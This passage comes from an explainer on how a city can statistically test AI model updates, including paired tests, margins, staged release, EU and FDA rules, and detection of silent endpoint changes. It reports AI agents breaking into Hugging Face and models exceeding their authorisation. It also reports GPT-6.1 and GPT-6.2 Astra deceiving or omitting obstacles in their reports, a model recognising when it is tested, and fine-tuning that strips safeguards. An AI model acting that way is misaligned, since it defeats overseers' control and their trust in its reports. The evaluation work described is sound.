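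McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 18 Somali answers that changed, just as the earlier comparison of refusals in Somali and English used only the pairs with different outcomes. If the update made no real difference, each changed answer was as likely to be a fix as a break. The chance of three or fewer fixes among 18 is then

(1 + 18 + 153 + 816) / 2¹⁸ = 0.38%

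Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.8%. That is below the 1.7% limit from a Bonferroni correction for three languages, so the update has very probably made the Somali answers worse. If staff ignored the pairing and treated 88% and 82% as results from two separate samples of 200, the p-value would be about 9%. Pairing gives a clearer result because both versions answer equally hard questions.

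Everything except the update has to stay the same between tests, including the documents the assistant consults and the people who mark the answers. Ideally, the markers don't know which version wrote which answer. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the saved copy of the model, the software around it and the run. A difference of that size between two published scores may therefore not be caused by the update.

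Some answers change even when staff run the same version twice. If the assistant has an 80% chance of answering each of 150 questions correctly, and always gives the same result on the rest, a second run will on average break 24 answers and fix 24. These random changes don't bias McNemar's test, because they are equally likely to break or fix an answer, but they make a real change harder to detect. Staff can run the old version twice to learn how many changes are normal. They can then ask both versions the 40 questions with broken answers several more times to find those the update consistently affects.

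### Setting a margin for "no worse than before"

A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. On 50 Spanish questions, for example, an update might break three answers and fix two. Measured accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, but the true fall could also be about 9 points.

To support a claim of "no worse", the city has to choose a margin before the test, meaning the largest fall it would accept. With b answers broken and f fixed out of n, the lower limit for the change in accuracy is approximately

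(f − b)/n − 1.64 × √(f + b − (f − b)²/n) / n

The new version passes if this limit is a smaller fall than the margin allows. For all 1,000 questions, the limit is a fall of about 0.6 points, so the update would pass even with a strict margin of 1 point. For the 200 Somali questions, it is a fall of about 9.4 points, so the update would fail with a margin of 5 points. The city therefore needs to apply the margin to each language separately.

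A narrow margin takes many questions. If the two versions are equally accurate and a share d of answers changes, the number of questions that gives an 80% chance of passing with a margin of m is

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × d / m²

If 9% of answers change, as in the example, the city needs about 220 Somali questions for a margin of 5 points and about 615 for a margin of 3. It could use the 3-point margin for topics such as eviction and accept a wider one for office opening hours.

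Five updates that each lower accuracy by 2 points could all pass a 3-point margin, so staff should also compare each new version with the one the city first accepted.

### Trying many versions

If an update fails testing, the provider will probably adjust it and try again. Suppose each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If ten such versions are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the provider also sees the test questions, its engineers may fix those particular answers and leave the underlying fault in place.

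*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which an AI system proposes changes to the rules that a monitor checks, such as how soon hospital staff should respond to an alarm. Lanotte's method tests each proposal only on cases that arise after it is selected. The proposal must do well both overall and on a protected set of cases. A single limit on the chance of error covers every approval the monitor ever makes. In Lanotte's simulations, proposals chosen for their overall success rate could still fail on the protected cases.

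The city could use all three ideas, treating Somali requests as protected cases. If it expects 12 updates a year and wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving any of them, it can allow about a 0.4% chance for each. For a 5-point margin, this roughly doubles the number of Somali questions needed, from 220 to about 435. Failed attempts have to count towards the 12, or the provider could keep trying until a version passed.

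### Parallel running and staged release

Questions written for a test can miss what residents ask. In parallel running, the old and new versions both answer the same real requests, but residents see only the old version's answers. This gives the city a paired test. At about 67 Somali requests a day, the city would have 400 pairs in six days.

Caseworkers can find out whether the update made things worse without marking every pair of answers, because McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. Software can pick out the pairs that seem to give different advice. Caseworkers can then mark those and a random sample of the rest, in case the software missed some.

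Parallel running has two main limits. After the first answer, the resident is replying to the old version, so the test can't show how the new version would have handled a longer conversation. And if the assistant can submit forms, staff have to stop the hidden version from submitting a second copy.

A staged release can show how residents react to the new version, such as whether they rephrase their questions or give up, which parallel running can't. The provider sends a small share of users to the new version and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. But 1% of a month's traffic is about 900 requests in English, 80 in Spanish and only 20 in Somali.

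The city can learn very little from those 20 requests. At the 88% baseline, six or more wrong answers out of 20 would occur by chance less than 3% of the time, so six is a reasonable alarm threshold. If accuracy has fallen to 68%, the city would reach that threshold only about two-thirds of the time, even if caseworkers checked every answer. If accuracy has fallen to 83%, the city would reach it about 11% of the time. If the 1% stage lasts three days, it will include about two Somali requests.

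The city could send a larger share of Somali requests to the new version, but this would expose more of the residents it is trying to protect. It would do better to require a minimum number of checked cases in each language before expanding the release, and to collect most of the Somali cases through parallel running. English speakers might then get the new version a week or two earlier. Each resident should stay on one version throughout the release, because someone who switches halfway through a conversation may get contradictory advice.

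Like the user trial before the GPT-4o rollback, a staged release can find only the faults that someone measures.

### Evidence that updates change behaviour

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. The share of GPT-4's generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%.

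Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, 2023) objected that the study had measured behaviour, not ability. Every number in the original test was prime, so a model's score depended on how often it answered "prime", whether or not it could do the arithmetic. The programs often failed because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

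The objection is right about ability, but a deployer still has to handle the change in behaviour. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had a serious fault in June, however good the code was. Chauvin and colleagues add that the versions in the study were openly different. The study shows that an announced update can break software that relies on the model, but it isn't evidence of secret changes.

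Further training can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024), Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it then complied with almost any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. If the city had its assistant trained on thousands of old letters about housing benefit, the city would therefore need to test again how the assistant responds to prohibited requests, even though the letters had nothing to do with them.

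### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to replace GPT-6 Astra with a newer model because the newer model had regressed. GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its authorisation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without the live product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

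OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not. In *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

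The regression may be linked to the model's increased persistence in completing tasks, which Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more work, but it may also be more likely to take unauthorised actions. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that Jain described the problem as a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". A single score for completed tasks could have risen while these faults got worse.

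The decision is good evidence that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor in important ways, and that a company will sometimes withhold it for that reason. But the reports include no scores for either evaluation, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the newer model was or whether OpenAI set its threshold before seeing the results. IANS also notes that nothing in the reports connects GPT-6.1 Astra with that year's break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

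OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. According to its system card, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Two months earlier, OpenAI had withheld another model partly because of a regression in reporting. The new regression may well be smaller, but without a published margin nobody outside the company can check.

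OpenAI also changed which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 Astra refuses, after finding that it resisted jailbreaks less well. A change like this needs its own tests, because a model that refuses dangerous requests more often may also refuse harmless ones more often.

Passing the tests it failed would not be enough to show that a model is fixed. Fazl Barez of Oxford University warned in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may leave its cause in place. He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. Fresh evidence also matters because, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that can tell may behave better in tests than in use. Real requests in a parallel run are probably harder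 for it to recognise as a test than a familiar list of questions.

### When an update has legal consequences

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". An update counts as one if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in the original assessment don't count.

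Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A city that only rewords the system prompt would probably remain a deployer. If the city turned a guide to the benefit rules into a tool for deciding claims, it would change the system's purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system. The Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change, such as a particular fall in accuracy, just as it sets none for the duty to suspend. These rules will affect the city only once the duties for high-risk systems start.

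In the US, the FDA lets makers of medical devices agree some changes in advance. Normally a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it describes the changes it expects to make in its original application, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. Under the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, a plan has three parts:

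- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, including the results that each must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A change that falls outside the plan, or fails the plan's own tests, can't go ahead under it.

The city could write a similar plan into its contract. The plan might let the provider load new income limits once the assistant has passed the test questions about them, but require the city's approval for new weights or filters. The city shouldn't base its decision to test on whether an update is legally a substantial modification, because an update that isn't one could still break 15 answers in Somali.

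### Fixing a version and detecting silent changes

A deployer can avoid many surprises by asking for a fixed version, identified by a name or date, and moving to a new one only after testing it. As with a rollback, the fixed version has to include the system prompt and filters as well as the weights.

The city also has to check that the version stays fixed. Chauvin and colleagues did this for 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers make models available to other software. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and requested one token, a word or part of a word, in reply. They recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

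The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. All but three of the changes involved models with public weights, which many companies can host. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The team had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, supplied the probabilities the method needs.

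Other methods use only the text of the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter which one it picks more often. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) collect 800 very short answers to a fixed set of prompts every few hours. Their software turns the answers into lists of numbers, measures how far the latest set is from the baseline set, and adds up the evidence of change over time.

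In controlled trials, the software needed one check to detect a new model, a new version, different serving software or less precisely stored weights. It needed 18 checks to detect a slight change to the temperature setting. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The software also monitored the model Kimi K2 at several hosts. It found no change at Moonshot, which makes the model, but flagged one at nearly every check at DeepInfra. A deployer can therefore get unstable behaviour from a model that is stable at another host.

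These tools detect that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. They can also miss changes outside the model, since sending the letter "x" would not reveal a new filter for Somali or a missing page of benefit rules. The city could also send a fixed set of, say, 50 questions in each language through the website residents use every week. If the answers change, staff would run the full paired test, using saved answers if the old version is no longer available.

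When the benefit rules change, staff have to correct the expected answers in the standing set and mark the saved answers again under the new rules. Otherwise, a version that correctly applies a new income limit will seem to have got worse. Staff should also withhold some questions from the provider, so that nobody can tune the assistant to the whole set.

### New baselines after an accepted update

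Leshin and colleagues' software adopts a new baseline automatically whenever it detects a change. This works for spotting the next change, but the city shouldn't reset its accuracy and refusal baselines automatically, because it would then accept a fault as normal without anyone deciding to. It should reset them only after a version has passed its tests in every group, and keep the earlier accepted levels for comparison.

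The city can obtain the new values before release by running the old and new versions in parallel. If the new version refuses 50 of 2,000 Somali requests during a month of parallel running, its first refusal baseline is 2.5%. The city can then set the Somali cumulative-sum chart to detect a rise from 2.5% to 5%, instead of from 4% to 8%, and restart it from zero on the day of release.

After the first full month of live use, staff should check the 2.5% figure against what residents experienced. They should also avoid releasing an update in the same week that the benefit rules change, because they couldn't easily tell which of the two had caused any rise in refusals.
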